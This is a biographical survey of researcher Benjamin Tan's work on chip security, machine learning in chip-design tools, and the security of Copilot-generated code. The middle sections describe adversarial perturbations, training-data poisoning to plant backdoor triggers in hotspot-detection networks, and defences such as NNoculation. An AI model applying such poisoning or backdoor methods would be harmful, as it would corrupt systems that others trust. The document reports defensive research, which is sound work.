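# Benjamin Tan: career and research in hardware security and AI-generated code

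## Education and career in Auckland, New York and Calgary

Benjamin Tan is a computer engineer who studies the security of computer hardware and of code written by AI systems. He grew up and trained in Auckland, New Zealand, worked at New York University (NYU) from 2019 to 2021, and is now a tenured Associate Professor at the University of Calgary in Canada. Other researchers and the press know him mostly for *Asleep at the Keyboard* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021), on which he was third author. He and his colleagues had GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code as a programmer types, complete 89 short programs in which a security mistake was easy to make. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable.

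The Copilot paper is part of Tan's longer body of work, much of it about chips. This work supports the view that engineers have to design security into chips and the software tools used to make them, and that developers have to check AI-written code. It also supports using language models to help repair flaws, as long as independent tests are used to check the repairs.

The University of Calgary lists him under his full name, Peng Seng Benjamin Tan, but he publishes as Benjamin Tan. Other researchers also publish under that name, so his affiliation and co-authors are a more reliable way to identify his papers than his name alone.

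### Basic terms

A system-on-chip (SoC) is a single chip that combines processors, memory and other components, often from several suppliers. Before manufacture, engineers describe its digital circuits in a language such as Verilog. They usually write at the register-transfer level (RTL), describing how data moves between storage elements on each clock cycle. Electronic design automation (EDA) is the software they use to design, check and prepare chips for manufacture.

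*Large Language Models and Attention-Based AI for Hardware Design and Security* (Ghimire, Mirfasihi and colleagues, 2025), a survey that Tan co-wrote, describes the usual steps in making a chip. A design team starts from a written specification, brings in ready-made circuit blocks from other firms, and writes the RTL. EDA tools translate the RTL into a network of logic gates and then into a physical layout, and a factory makes, packages and tests the chip. Much of Tan's hardware research concerns what can go wrong before the factory stage, when designers can still fix a problem by editing a file.

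The American non-profit MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue of types of security weakness. CWE-89, for instance, is SQL injection, in which an attacker's text runs as a database command. MITRE added hardware weaknesses in 2020, and Tan's software and hardware studies both use the catalogue as their standard for assessing security.

A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text or code and continues or answers an input, called the prompt. In 2021, Copilot ran on an LLM from OpenAI's Codex family.

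### University of Auckland

Tan earned a B.E. with honours in 2014 and a Ph.D. in 2019, both in computer systems engineering at the University of Auckland. His doctoral oral examination was in November 2018, according to his website, so he had finished the research before he left for New York.

Morteza Biglari-Abhari and Zoran Salcic supervised Tan's thesis, *Improving the Security of Multiprocessor-based Embedded System Designs*. An embedded system is a computer built into another device, and the thesis dealt with those that use several processors. Tan and his supervisors published a conference paper from this work in 2016 and two journal articles in 2017. In all three papers, they treat security as a property of the whole system that should be addressed while the design can still be changed. Tan's later work on SoCs continues this approach.

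In 2018 he was also a Professional Teaching Fellow in the Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering. He received a Student's Choice Top Teacher Award there, which put him among the top 15 teachers in the faculty. His earliest recorded research prize, from the same year, was the Outstanding Paper Award of an IEEE conference on engineering education, for a study with A. T. Chen and K. I. Wang of how students see peer assessment of their writing.

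### New York University

In January 2019 Tan joined NYU's Center for Cybersecurity as a postdoctoral associate with Ramesh Karri. According to a profile of Karri by NYU Tandon, the university's engineering school, he co-founded the centre in 2009 and co-directed it from 2016 to 2024, so he was a co-director throughout Tan's time there.

Tan's research soon widened to include machine learning. By June 2019 he, Karri, Siddharth Garg and others had posted a paper on whether an attacker could fool the machine learning then entering chip-design software, and that autumn he gave talks on the problem at two workshops. In September 2020 he, Hammond Pearce and Karri released a paper on generating Verilog automatically from English descriptions, nine months before GitHub released Copilot, the product he became known for studying. His interest in models that write code therefore began with hardware.

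NYU later made him a Research Assistant Professor. His biographies give the order of the two posts but not the date of the change. In 2020, CSAW, an annual student-run cybersecurity event that the NYU centre holds, included a contest in logic locking, a way of protecting chip designs. The contest's organisers' page still listed him as a Post-Doctoral Associate, which would put the promotion in 2020 or 2021 if the title was current. This is the best evidence for the date, but it is weak because the biography on the page repeats the 2019 text word for word, so the title may have been out of date.

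### University of Calgary

Tan moved to Calgary in September 2021 as a tenure-track Assistant Professor in the Department of Electrical and Software Engineering, part of the Schulich School of Engineering. According to his University of Calgary staff profile, *Peng Seng Benjamin Tan*, he is now a tenured Associate Professor and leads the Calgary Intelligent Systems & Hardware Research Group, or CalgaryISH. He served as the department's Acting Associate Head (Graduate Studies) in 2025–2026. The university describes this role in the past tense, so his term seems to be over. The July 2026 revision of Ghimire and colleagues' survey still lists him at Calgary.

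The university does not give the year of his promotion, but it came after autumn 2021, when the organisers' page for CSAW's *Logic Locking Conquest 2021* (2021) listed him as an Assistant Professor. He seems to have received tenure at the same time, since the longest version of his biography mentions the two together. Tan's own website, where the latest news item is his move to Calgary, still lists him as "Assistant Professor". One line of his university profile reads "Associate Assistant Professor", which looks like a half-finished edit because the rest of the page is clear about his rank.

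In the University of Calgary's *Benjamin Tan, Ph.D*, Tan describes his group's interests to prospective graduate students as open questions. They include whether designers can add structures to a chip that monitor and patch security violations, whether software can find bugs in RTL code and help the people who write it, and how a company can keep a rival from reverse-engineering its design. He notes that security measures take up resources on the chip and that an embedded system may also have real-time deadlines, so the designer has to state the security goals and meet them along with the system's other requirements. He asks applicants for experience in programming or hardware design. A background in cybersecurity is welcome but optional.

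### Which university the two LLM papers belong to

Tan moved from NYU to Calgary in September 2021, in the middle of his best-known work, and the two LLM papers from that period are easy to credit to the wrong institution. The NYU Center for Cybersecurity described all five Copilot paper authors as its affiliates in *CCS researchers find Github CoPilot generates vulnerable code 40% of the time* (2021), published in October, a month after Tan had started at Calgary. A year later, NYU Tandon named the other four authors but not Tan in *Award-winning Tandon researchers are exposing the flaws underwriting AI-generated code*. The paper now lists Tan at Calgary and the other four at NYU.

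Pearce and colleagues posted the first version of their Copilot study on 20 August 2021, under a different title, and gave Tan's address as NYU. They changed it to Calgary in a revision. GitHub had released Copilot only that June, so the study, from the first experiments to the first public draft, took place during Tan's last months in New York.

In *Examining Zero-Shot Vulnerability Repair with Large Language Models*, Pearce, Tan and colleagues (2021) tested whether models could fix security flaws without any training for that task. The first version, posted on 3 December 2021, already lists Tan's affiliation as Calgary. He therefore published the repair study as an outside partner of the team he had worked with on the Copilot study as a member of NYU. He had been working with Pearce and Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a software-security researcher, since 2020, when all three were at NYU.

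### Main collaborators

Five people from NYU are frequent co-authors of Tan's. Karri co-authored nearly all of his papers from the New York years. Garg worked with him on machine learning for chip design from the first months of that work. Pearce, who like Tan has a doctorate in computer engineering from Auckland, is first author of both LLM papers. Baleegh Ahmad was a doctoral student at the time of the Copilot study and later studied the same questions in hardware. In *Fixing Hardware Security Bugs with Large Language Models* (2023), Ahmad, Thakur and colleagues, including Tan, Karri and Pearce, prompted models to repair flawed Verilog.

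The group has since spread out. Pearce had left for UNSW Sydney by July 2023, when UNSW published *CSE welcomes Dr Aditya Joshi and Dr Hammond Pearce* (2023), and the NYU Center for Cybersecurity's page *Hammond Pearce* lists him as a visiting scientist. Dolan-Gavitt spent ten years at NYU and then went into industry. He works at the company XBOW on AI agents for offensive security, which look for ways to break into systems, according to *Brendan Dolan-Gavitt*, a guest page for the podcast Smashing Security. Ahmad received his doctorate in 2025, as NYU Tandon noted when the group's paper on VeriGen, an LLM for writing Verilog, won a journal prize.

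| Collaborator | Post around 2021–2022 | Latest known post | Joint work with Tan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramesh Karri | Professor and co-director of the Center for Cybersecurity, NYU | Professor and chair of electrical and computer engineering, NYU | Postdoctoral host; SoC patching, machine learning in EDA, Copilot and repair studies |
| Siddharth Garg | Faculty member, NYU | Professor of electrical and computer engineering, NYU | Attacks on machine learning in EDA, and defences, from 2019; VeriGen |
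| Hammond Pearce | Research assistant professor, NYU | Senior Lecturer, UNSW Sydney | Verilog from English (2020); Copilot and repair studies; VeriGen |
| Brendan Dolan-Gavitt | Assistant professor of computer science and engineering, NYU | Distinguished Engineer, XBOW | Treating neural networks with hidden planted behaviour (2020); Copilot and repair studies; VeriGen |
| Baleegh Ahmad | Ph.D. student, NYU | Ph.D. from NYU, 2025 | Copilot and repair studies; finding CWEs early in hardware design (2022); repair of Verilog (2023) |

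The Copilot and repair papers have the same five authors, and most of the Verilog work involves the same people, so agreement among these papers is weaker evidence than agreement between separate laboratories would be. The case for Tan's positions therefore depends partly on what other groups found when they repeated or extended the experiments.

### Teaching, funding and student competitions

Tan's courses at Calgary relate closely to his research. He taught embedded systems interfacing each autumn from 2022 to 2024, and a broader course on embedded software and hardware in 2023 and 2024. He also taught a course on digital signal processors in the winters of 2022 and 2023, which changed in 2024 to cover application-specific processors and accelerators under the same course number. In 2023 the Schulich School gave him its Research Excellence Award and its Undergraduate Training Excellence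 Award. He is a Senior Member of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, and a Professional Member of Alberta's association of engineers and geoscientists.

The University of Calgary lists the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council of Canada (NSERC) and the provincial agency Alberta Innovates as Tan's Canadian funders. His American funders are the National Science Foundation (NSF), the defence research agency DARPA and the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC), an industry consortium. His older website named only the NSF, so the wider support probably dates from his Calgary years. His work with the chip maker Intel goes back further. He gave an online talk at the company in June 2020, and both his old and new biographies mention joint projects with it.

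He has also helped run CSAW's logic-locking contest since 2019, first as coordinating assistant and then, from Calgary, as coordinator. Logic locking adds extra circuitry to a chip so that it works properly only with a secret key. It is meant to stop a factory or buyer from copying the design, making unauthorised extra chips or inserting malicious changes. In a later edition, supported by the NSF, student teams attacked locked designs in an "oracle-less" setting, without a working unlocked chip to compare against.

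The contest was a response to several shortcomings in published locking techniques and in how researchers evaluated them, which Tan, Karri, Limaye and colleagues (2020) reviewed in *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security*. They borrowed an approach from competitions elsewhere in cybersecurity, letting the wider community attack the designs to see which ones withstood the attacks.

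## Security of chips and of the machine learning used to design them

Logic locking deals with one threat, the theft or misuse of a finished design. Tan's hardware research starts from the more general position that security should be one of a chip's stated requirements, like its speed and size. On his University of Calgary profile, he says this is needed because SoCs are growing more complex and use circuit blocks from outside suppliers, both of which can introduce security threats.

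He applies the same reasoning to EDA software, in which neural networks have begun to do jobs that slower, conventional programs used to do.

### Security as a design requirement

Tan's doctoral research concerned embedded systems in which several processors sit on one chip and usually share memory and the wiring that connects them. An attacker who takes over the program on one processor may therefore be able to read or corrupt another program's data, even if that other program has no flaws. Securing each program separately does not remove this risk, so Tan and his supervisors worked on securing the system as a whole.

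Their 2016 paper covered chips that combine different kinds of processor. One of the 2017 articles dealt with decentralised security, and the other with automating the design process so that it takes security into account. Tan also lists a work-in-progress paper on customising a multiprocessor chip for a particular application to make it more secure. This approach suits embedded systems because the designer usually knows in advance which programs the device will run and can fit the protection to them, which would be impossible for a laptop.

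Even a careful designer will miss some flaws, though. In 2020 Tan, Jason Fung of Intel, Krishnendu Chakrabarty, Karri and Rana Elnaggar published a paper on detecting and patching vulnerable circuit blocks in SoCs that are already in use. A software company can send customers a corrected program, but a chip's gates and wires are fixed once it is made. In *Challenges and Opportunities for Hardware-Assisted Security Improvements in the Field*, Tan (2022) describes the prevailing attitude that silicon is "almost impossible to modify".

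One way around this is to include extra circuits that monitor the chip and respond when its behaviour changes unexpectedly. The designer has to add them before manufacture, without knowing which flaw will turn up, so the need to prepare for patching after sale is a reason to think about security earlier. A monitor is of little use if it isn't connected to the affected signals, and one that never finds anything still takes up space on every chip sold. Tan lists choosing which security hardware to include as one of the problems that designers still find hard.

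### What the logic-locking benchmark found

Tan and colleagues found that published tests of how well logic locking protects chips were hard to compare. Researchers chose different key lengths and set time limits for attacks that ranged from seconds to days. Many used test circuits from 1985 with at most about 3,000 gates, while blocks in real SoCs can have over 100,000. They also often had to rebuild each other's methods from incomplete descriptions.

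For the benchmark, two expert teams locked a common set of circuits and other teams tried to recover the keys. More than 40 people in 18 teams took part over about three months. The main circuits had between 16,000 and 32,000 gates, and each carried two locks. One, random logic locking, scatters extra gates throughout the circuit. The other, SFLL-rem, defends against a well-known attack in which a solver compares possible keys with the behaviour of a working chip and discards those that do not match. SFLL-rem is built so that each comparison rules out only one key. An 80-bit key has about 10<sup>24</sup> possible values, so the solver could not finish in any practical amount of time.

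Several teams recovered every bit of the random-locking keys they attacked, and one needed less than a minute for the largest circuit. No team recovered a complete SFLL-rem key. No team fully broke a separate set of circuits locked with a secret sequence of inputs either, but few tried. Tan and colleagues therefore described SFLL-rem and the sequence-based lock as "unbroken" in this exercise.

That result has limits. SFLL-rem causes few errors when its key is wrong, so an attacker who has the random-locking key can guess the rest and get a circuit that is nearly always right. This might be good enough for copying a consumer product, but not a safety-critical one. In a side experiment, another team simulated a processor containing small locked circuits and found that it still ran various programs correctly with some incorrect keys. The benchmark also left out attacks that physically probe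 the chip. Tan and colleagues argued that such probing becomes very difficult as transistors shrink, and that other protections should deal with it.

The contest has not settled the matter. *Revisiting Logic Encryption* (2025) cites it alongside several attacks that use machine learning and need no working chip, an approach the organisers had called an open challenge. In 2021, after the contest, Tan and partners including a University of Utah group published a study of another method, "redaction", in which designers replace part of a circuit with reprogrammable logic and program it after manufacture, so that the factory never sees that part of the design.

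### Hiding defects from a neural network

Tan's main example of risky machine learning in EDA is the detection of lithographic hotspots. Factories use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon, and the features are much smaller than the light's wavelength, so some parts of a layout print badly. Engineers call these parts hotspots. A physics simulation can find them accurately but takes a long time for a whole chip. A neural network can treat the layout as an image and check each small area for hotspots much faster.

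In *Are Adversarial Perturbations a Showstopper for ML-Based CAD?* (2019), Liu, Yang and colleagues tested whether someone could abuse this shortcut. (CAD, computer-aided design, here means the same as EDA.) In their scenario, a dishonest supplier sells a circuit block with a poor layout to a company that checks it with a neural network. The supplier makes an adversarial perturbation, a small deliberate change to the input that causes a wrong answer.

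The change had to look like normal engineering, so the attack only added more of the tiny bars that designers often place near shapes to help them print better. It kept the bars at least 40 nanometres apart and out of forbidden zones, and it did not alter the working parts of the circuit.

Liu and colleagues generated 10,403 layout images, simulated each one to see whether it contained a hotspot, and trained a smaller and a larger network on 8,000 of them. They then attacked hotspot layouts that the networks had labelled correctly, adding one bar at a time until the network labelled the layout as free of hotspots or they had added 20 bars. In the white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's internal weights and uses them to calculate where a bar would change the answer most. In the black-box attack, the attacker sees only the network's answers and confidence scores, and tries every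 permitted position.

An added bar might repair the hotspot, making the network's new output correct, so Liu and colleagues also simulated the altered layouts. The last column below shows the product of their two success figures, which is the share of attacks that hid a real defect.

| Network and attack | Network's answer changed | Of these, still a hotspot in simulation | Real defect hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
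| Smaller, white-box | 99.7% | 84.4% | about 84% |
| Larger, white-box | 85.5% | 77.4% | about 66% |
| Smaller, black-box | 99.7% | 86.7% | about 86% |
| Larger, black-box | 93.3% | 77.9% | about 73% |

The attack is weaker than its headline figure of 99.7% suggests, but it still worked in most cases. On average, the added bars covered at most 0.5% of the layout, and a single bar was enough for roughly a tenth of the layouts on which the attack succeeded. White-box attacks took under a minute per layout on average, and black-box attacks took 6 to 11 minutes.

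As a defence, Liu and colleagues added altered layouts to the training data, correctly labelled as hotspots, and retrained the smaller network. After two rounds, the white-box attack still succeeded 37.2% of the time, and the network was as accurate as before on ordinary layouts. They concluded that adversarial perturbations are "not necessarily a showstopper" if designers prepare for them, but they measured the improvement only against the white-box attack.

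Another reason for caution is that the detectors were too inaccurate for a company to rely on. Even without an attack, both networks missed more than a quarter of hotspots and raised false alarms on 28% of good layouts. Liu and colleagues partly addressed this by attacking a detector that was over 90% accurate on layouts from a 2012 contest, and it was vulnerable too. They could not simulate the altered contest layouts because the organisers had not released the necessary settings, so it is less certain that those layouts still contained the defects.

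The factory could produce faulty chips if the buyer's engineers trust the network and skip simulating the full layout before manufacture. Engineers who run the simulation will find the hidden hotspots and lose only time.

Outside Tan's group, Pan, Chang and colleagues also treat adversarial perturbations as a risk to chip design in *Robustify ML-based lithography hotspot detectors*, and try to reduce that risk by changing the network's training objective. Tan worked with Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) on detectors whose predictions engineers can interpret, in *Interpretable CNN-Based Lithographic Hotspot Detection Through Error Marker Learning*. This work follows from the 2019 study's question of what a network has really learned about printing if one extra bar can change its answer.

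### Poisoning the training data

The supplier in the 2019 study attacks a detector that someone else has trained properly. In *Poisoning the (Data) Well in ML-Based CAD* (2020), Liu, Tan and colleagues considered an insider who tampers with the detector's training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off.

The attackers are a few dishonest engineers among the many whose layouts go into the training set. They choose a trigger, a shape that can appear in a layout, and contribute examples that teach the network to associate it with good printing. The company then trains a detector that is accurate on ordinary layouts, so normal testing does not expose the manipulation. When the attackers later want to hide a hotspot, they put the shape next to it and the detector passes the layout. Unlike the dishonest supplier, they do not have to search for a new change each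 time.

The experiments show that the attack is possible but not that it is likely, and the assumption that an insider can alter the training data is open to question. Chip companies guard their design data, and an engineer with this much access could probably do damage in simpler ways. The researchers respond that the attack needs only a small fraction of contributors to be dishonest and is hard to notice. Liu and colleagues also noted in 2019 that chip design relies on tools from many vendors, and that an attack could come through any of them. *Training Data Poisoning in ML-CAD* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2021), the longer journal version, keeps the malicious insider as the threat. The assumption seems reasonable for a company that pools layouts from many teams or buys a trained detector, but much less so for one that generates and checks all of its own training data.

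In 2020 the group proposed a defence, which Tan lists as *Bias Busters*. The backdoor works because the poisoned data are deliberately biased to pair the trigger shape with the label "no hotspot". The defence adds examples to the training data to remove such biases, so that the shape no longer predicts the label. Because this has to be done during training, it cannot help a company that has bought a finished network.

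*NNoculation* (Veldanda, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which Tan co-authored with Garg, Karri, Dolan-Gavitt and others, proposes a way for the buyer of a neural network that may contain a backdoor to repair it using a small set of clean images. The buyer retrains a copy of the network on those images and on versions with random noise added, which weakens the backdoor. The buyer then runs the original and the retrained copy side by side and sets aside any input on which they disagree, since it probably contains the backdoor's trigger. Once there are 200 such images, the buyer uses them to train another neural network to add the trigger to clean images. The buyer gives these new images their correct labels and retrains both copies on them. The networks used to test the method recognised faces, traffic signs and other ordinary images rather than chip layouts.

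In one test, wearing a pair of sunglasses made a face-recognition network identify anyone as a person the attacker had chosen. The trigger worked almost every time at first, 35% of the time after the initial retraining, and never after the full treatment. Accuracy on clean images fell from 97.9% to 92.0%. Across the main set of attacks, the success rate ended below 4%, and accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 percentage points.

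The second stage can learn only from attacks that occur. In their main comparison, Veldanda and colleagues assumed that a fifth of incoming images contained the trigger, though just over 4% was enough in one test. Someone sabotaging a chip might need to hide only a few hotspots, which would give the defence little to learn from.

### DAVE: from English to Verilog

In *DAVE*, Pearce, Tan and Karri (2020) further trained the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a general language model from OpenAI, to turn English instructions into Verilog. They found the Verilog available online too uneven to train on, so they wrote a few dozen sentence templates and had a program fill them with different signal names and operations, producing thousands of English requests with matching code.

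Some requests could be translated almost word for word, such as putting the result of "a" NAND "b" in "c". Others took some reasoning. In one, a car has four door sensors and a warning light, all "active-low", meaning that 0 stands for "open" or "on". The light should come on when any door is open. DAVE correctly joined the four sensor signals with AND, which gives 0 if any of them is 0, although the word "any" would suggest OR to a beginner.

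DAVE gave the expected answer in 94.8% of all tests. To test it on unfamiliar wording, Pearce and colleagues kept some templates out of the training data. DAVE did nearly as well on most of these, but its accuracy fell to 71.5% on one, where almost all the errors came from confusing a circuit's enable signal with its reset signal. When a request combined two to four tasks, accuracy was much lower, at 52% for familiar templates and 41.2% for unfamiliar ones. The code nearly always had valid syntax, so a compiler would not have caught these mistakes.

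The requests were also much simpler than real design work. Each had a single expected answer, and DAVE almost never had to introduce a signal not mentioned in the request. GPT-2 could produce at most 1,024 tokens (words or symbols), which kept the circuits short. *DAVE* tested whether the code matched the request, not whether it was secure. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Automated Verilog RTL Code Generation* (2022) later described DAVE as a small model for "a limited set of functions" and used larger models on a wider range of design tasks.

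## The GitHub Copilot study and the case for checking AI-generated code

The Copilot study examined whether the generated code was secure, while the tests of DAVE had checked whether the code did what was asked. The idea came from Pearce, who joined Copilot's waiting list within an hour of its release, according to NYU Tandon. After a few days of using it on personal projects, he noticed it was introducing bugs and possible security flaws.

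### Why the likeliest code can be insecure

Pearce and colleagues begin with how Copilot's model works. OpenAI trained the model on public code from GitHub, and it continues a program by producing the text most likely to come next. If much of the public code for a task is careless, the most likely continuation may be careless too.

Good practice also changes over time, while old code stays online. For example, Copilot often suggested scrambling passwords for storage with MD5, a method that programmers once considered safe and now know to be weak.

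The researchers concluded that developers should "remain vigilant" and use security tools alongside Copilot. They also wanted such tools to be used in training the models. They still expected Copilot to make programmers more productive, and they kept using it themselves. GitHub already told users in its documentation to test the code and apply their own judgment. The researchers meant the study to show how much checking users would need to do.

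### How the experiment worked

For the main test, Pearce and colleagues used MITRE's 2021 list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses. They left out seven, mostly because CodeQL could not detect them or a short piece of code could not show whether they were present. For each of the other 18, they prepared three scenarios, each a short, unfinished program in C or Python. None contained the weakness at the start, but a programmer who finished the code in the obvious way could easily introduce it. Some scenarios came from examples published by MITRE or in CodeQL's documentation, and the researchers wrote the rest.

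The researchers asked Copilot for 25 completions of each scenario. They automatically fixed small errors such as a missing brace, then discarded duplicates and any completions that still would not compile. They checked each remaining program only for the weakness its scenario targeted. Where possible they used CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool, which looks for flaws in code without running it. They checked the rest by hand.

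In one scenario, Copilot had to convert three random numbers to text. Its top suggestion set aside 32 characters of memory for each number, but a number could need 48, so the program could write past the end of that memory and corrupt adjacent data. This weakness, called an out-of-bounds write, ranked first on MITRE's list.

The researchers were cautious about counting programs as vulnerable. If Copilot built an unsafe database command but stopped before the line that would run it, they marked the program as safe. They also ignored any flaw other than the one they were looking for. However, they counted a program as vulnerable if that weakness was present, without testing whether an attacker could exploit it.

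### How the results add up to 40%

After the main test, the researchers ran two smaller ones. In the first, they varied the prompt for a single weakness, and in the second, they asked for Verilog code.

| Test | Scenarios | Valid programs | Vulnerable programs | Share vulnerable | Scenarios with a vulnerable top suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 weaknesses, in C and Python | 54 | 1,084 | 477 | 44.0% | 24 |
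| Variations on one SQL prompt, in Python | 17 | 407 | 152 | 37.3% | 4 |
| Six hardware weaknesses, in Verilog | 18 | 198 | 56 | 28.3% | 7 |
| Total | 89 | 1,689 | 685 | 40.6% | 35 |

The paper gives the total vulnerability rate as 40.73%, slightly more than its own counts support, but the difference does not affect the conclusion. Copilot's top suggestion was vulnerable in 39% of scenarios, so it was hardly safer than the rest. This matters because Copilot shows that suggestion first, and a beginner may well accept it.

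The share of vulnerable programs varied widely. In the main test, 50% of the C programs and 38% of the Python programs were vulnerable. In one C scenario, all 24 programs used memory without checking that the computer had provided it. In a Python scenario about redirecting web visitors, none of the 18 programs was vulnerable. The overall share therefore depends on which tests the researchers included, and almost a quarter of the programs came from variations on one SQL prompt.

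The lower share for Verilog does not show that Copilot was safer for hardware, because the weaknesses were different and the researchers judged all the Verilog programs by hand. Copilot also had trouble writing valid Verilog. It confused the language with similar ones, and for one scenario it produced nothing usable. Pearce and colleagues attributed this mostly to the smaller amount of Verilog in its training data.

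A hardware flaw can also be hard to see in the code. *In Need of 'Pair' Review*, a set of slides by Pearce, Tan and colleagues for a 2022 talk, shows a circuit from Copilot that was supposed to lock a register. The software that turns Verilog into gates removed the lock signals because they had no effect.

### How nearby code changed the suggestions

The SQL test is the clearest evidence that Copilot followed the surrounding code. The scenario was a web application that removes an email address from all mailing lists. Such a program is open to SQL injection if it pastes the address into the database command instead of passing it separately.

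With the original prompt, 6 of 25 programs were vulnerable. When the researchers added a second, safely written database function to the file, none of the 18 valid programs was vulnerable. When they wrote the added function unsafely instead, 17 of 18 programs were vulnerable.

Other changes had smaller effects. Naming a popular Python library's author as the programmer produced 4 vulnerable programs out of 25, while naming Pearce produced 11 out of 24. Asking for the code "in a secure manner" produced 10 out of 25, more than the original prompt. With so few programs per prompt, differences of this size could easily be due to chance, and Pearce and colleagues warn that their samples may be too small for statistical conclusions. The contrast between 0 and 17 out of 18 is much harder to explain by chance.

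A project that already has unsafe code is therefore likely to get more of it. Dolan-Gavitt told NYU Tandon that for programmers who pay little attention to security, the tool "can have a multiplication effect". Developers also have a reason to fix old code before using an assistant on a project, though the researchers tested this effect with only one weakness and one short program.

### What the 40% does not measure

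The study's main limitation is that the researchers chose scenarios in which a security mistake was easy to make. The 40% vulnerability rate does not apply to all of Copilot's suggestions, although people often quote it as if it did. TechRadar's *GitHub autopilot "highly likely" to introduce bugs and vulnerabilities, report claims* did so, as did *Developers and Generative AI* (2026) in a summary of earlier research.

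The rate is lower on some other tasks. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) cites a test by Siddiq and colleagues on HumanEval, a set of programming problems meant to measure correctness. Only about 2% of Copilot's answers had certain CWEs. These problems offer few chances to make a security mistake, so the figure probably understates the risk in a web application.

Code from real projects looks worse. *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code* (Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) cites a study by Fu and colleagues, who found a weakness in about 36% of the Copilot-written code they examined from public GitHub projects. This is close to the 2021 result, but partly by coincidence, because Fu and colleagues counted many kinds of weakness, while Pearce and colleagues looked for only one kind in each program.

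In his commentary on the paper, *Unsafe Code Still a Hurdle Copilot Must Clear*, Thorsten Holz accepted the case for human oversight but also noted that the scenarios were artificial and that the share of unsafe code might be different in practice.

The study also did not test whether the programs worked. If a prompt asked Copilot to delete a database record and it updated the record instead, the study could still count the program as safe. A developer would probably reject many such programs, so the share of vulnerable programs among those worth keeping could be higher or lower than 40%.

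### Comparisons with human programmers

Pearce and colleagues did not test people on the same scenarios, so their results cannot show whether Copilot made security worse. Two later studies addressed this question.

Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022), in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, tested Copilot at 153 places in real C and C++ projects where a programmer had written a security flaw that someone later fixed. They deleted the flawed lines and everything after them, and had Copilot continue from there. They compared Copilot's code with the original flaw and the fix, and three graduate students judged the code that matched neither exactly.

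Copilot repeated the flaw in 51 cases (33%), wrote the fix in 39 (25%) and did something else in 63 (41%). Asare and colleagues concluded that Copilot was not as bad as human developers. The comparison favours Copilot, however, because they picked only places where a person had introduced a flaw, so Copilot could match the human record or improve on it but could not do worse. They also did not check the 63 other programs for new flaws. The result shows that Copilot did not always copy human mistakes, but not whether it or a typical programmer would write safer code for a new task.

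*Lost at C* is a better test of that question because it was a randomised trial. Tan was not an author, but Pearce, Karri and Dolan-Gavitt were. Sandoval and colleagues gave programmers, nearly all of them students, two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C. Half had an assistant that worked like Copilot and used an OpenAI Codex model. Of the 105 people who signed up, 58 handed in code, 29 in each group. Three of the researchers read all of it together, without knowing who had used the assistant.

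The assisted group had slightly fewer severe flaws per line of code on average. The researchers had decided in advance to test whether the assistant raised the rate by more than 10%, a margin borrowed from medical trials. They could rule out an increase that large at the usual level of statistical confidence for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly could not for functions that also passed basic tests (p = 0.06).

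The assisted group had 2.21 severe flaws per function, slightly more than the other group's 2.09. It also finished more functions, so its compiling code contained 451 severe flaws in total, compared with 290 in the other group. An assistant that leaves the error rate unchanged can still increase the number of flaws that someone has to find, because people write more code with it.

Sandoval and colleagues also traced the source of the assisted group's flaws. Participants had written 60% of the code and 63% of the flaws themselves, so the assistant's code was about as flawed as theirs. The researchers wrote that this suggests security concerns about the tools "might not be as severe as initially suggested". They had tested only one unusual assignment in one language, mostly with students, and called for larger and more varied studies.

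Majdinasab and colleagues, however, cite an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with access to an OpenAI model wrote significantly less secure code than people without it. The effect of an assistant probably depends on the task and the user. Careful teams review human code too, so the case for checking an assistant's code does not depend on its being worse than human code.

### A later version of Copilot

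Majdinasab and colleagues repeated the Python part of the main test with a newer version of Copilot. Using the same 29 scenarios, which cover 12 weaknesses, they found that 112 of 411 programs (27%) were vulnerable. The original rate was 38%, though they report it as 36.5% because they miscopied one of the 2021 results in their table.

That looks like a clear improvement, and there was reason to expect one because GitHub had announced a filter in February 2023 to block common insecure patterns, including SQL injection and passwords written directly into the code. No program in the repeat study contained such a password, compared with 23 of 65 in 2021.

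Some of the improvement may come from changes in how the researchers checked the code, though. The custom CodeQL queries from 2021 no longer worked, so they used others for the password scenarios and for one about unpacking archive files. In three scenarios about storing users' passwords, they chose to ignore the strength of the hashing method, although weak methods such as MD5 were the main problem in 2021. The number of vulnerable programs in those three scenarios fell from 40 of 61 to 3 of 46.

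Without these seven scenarios, the share of vulnerable programs, calculated from the published counts, was 34% in 2021 and 35% in the repeat. This calculation may understate the improvement, because it also removes some cases in which GitHub's filter probably helped. Still, the evidence for a general improvement is weaker than it appears from the headline figures. In the scenarios about loading untrusted data, that share rose from 29% to 61%.

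### Current models

The 40% figure applies to the 2021 preview version of Copilot, and current models are very different. In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial models on Python requests that tend to lead to vulnerable code. Without security instructions, the models produced safe code only 9.9% to 33.1% of the time.

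Those rates show that models much more capable than the 2021 Copilot still often write unsafe code when given requests that tend to elicit it. The rates look worse than Copilot's, but the requests were different, so the comparison does not show that models have become less secure. Xu and colleagues describe OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet as the leading models of the time, so newer ones may do better.

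A general instruction to write secure code helped all six models, unlike the similar comment in the 2021 test. But across these models and six with openly available weights, the average rate of safe code with that instruction was only 33.9%. The rate rose to 91.2% when Xu and colleagues had a language model predict which CWEs a task was likely to involve and added short descriptions of them to the prompt. Adding randomly chosen CWEs gave only 44.2%, so most of the benefit came from identifying the relevant ones.

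This supports the original explanation and adds to it. Current models can often write the safe version but don't unless something in the prompt points to the danger. In 2021, a safe function elsewhere in the file may have had the same effect.

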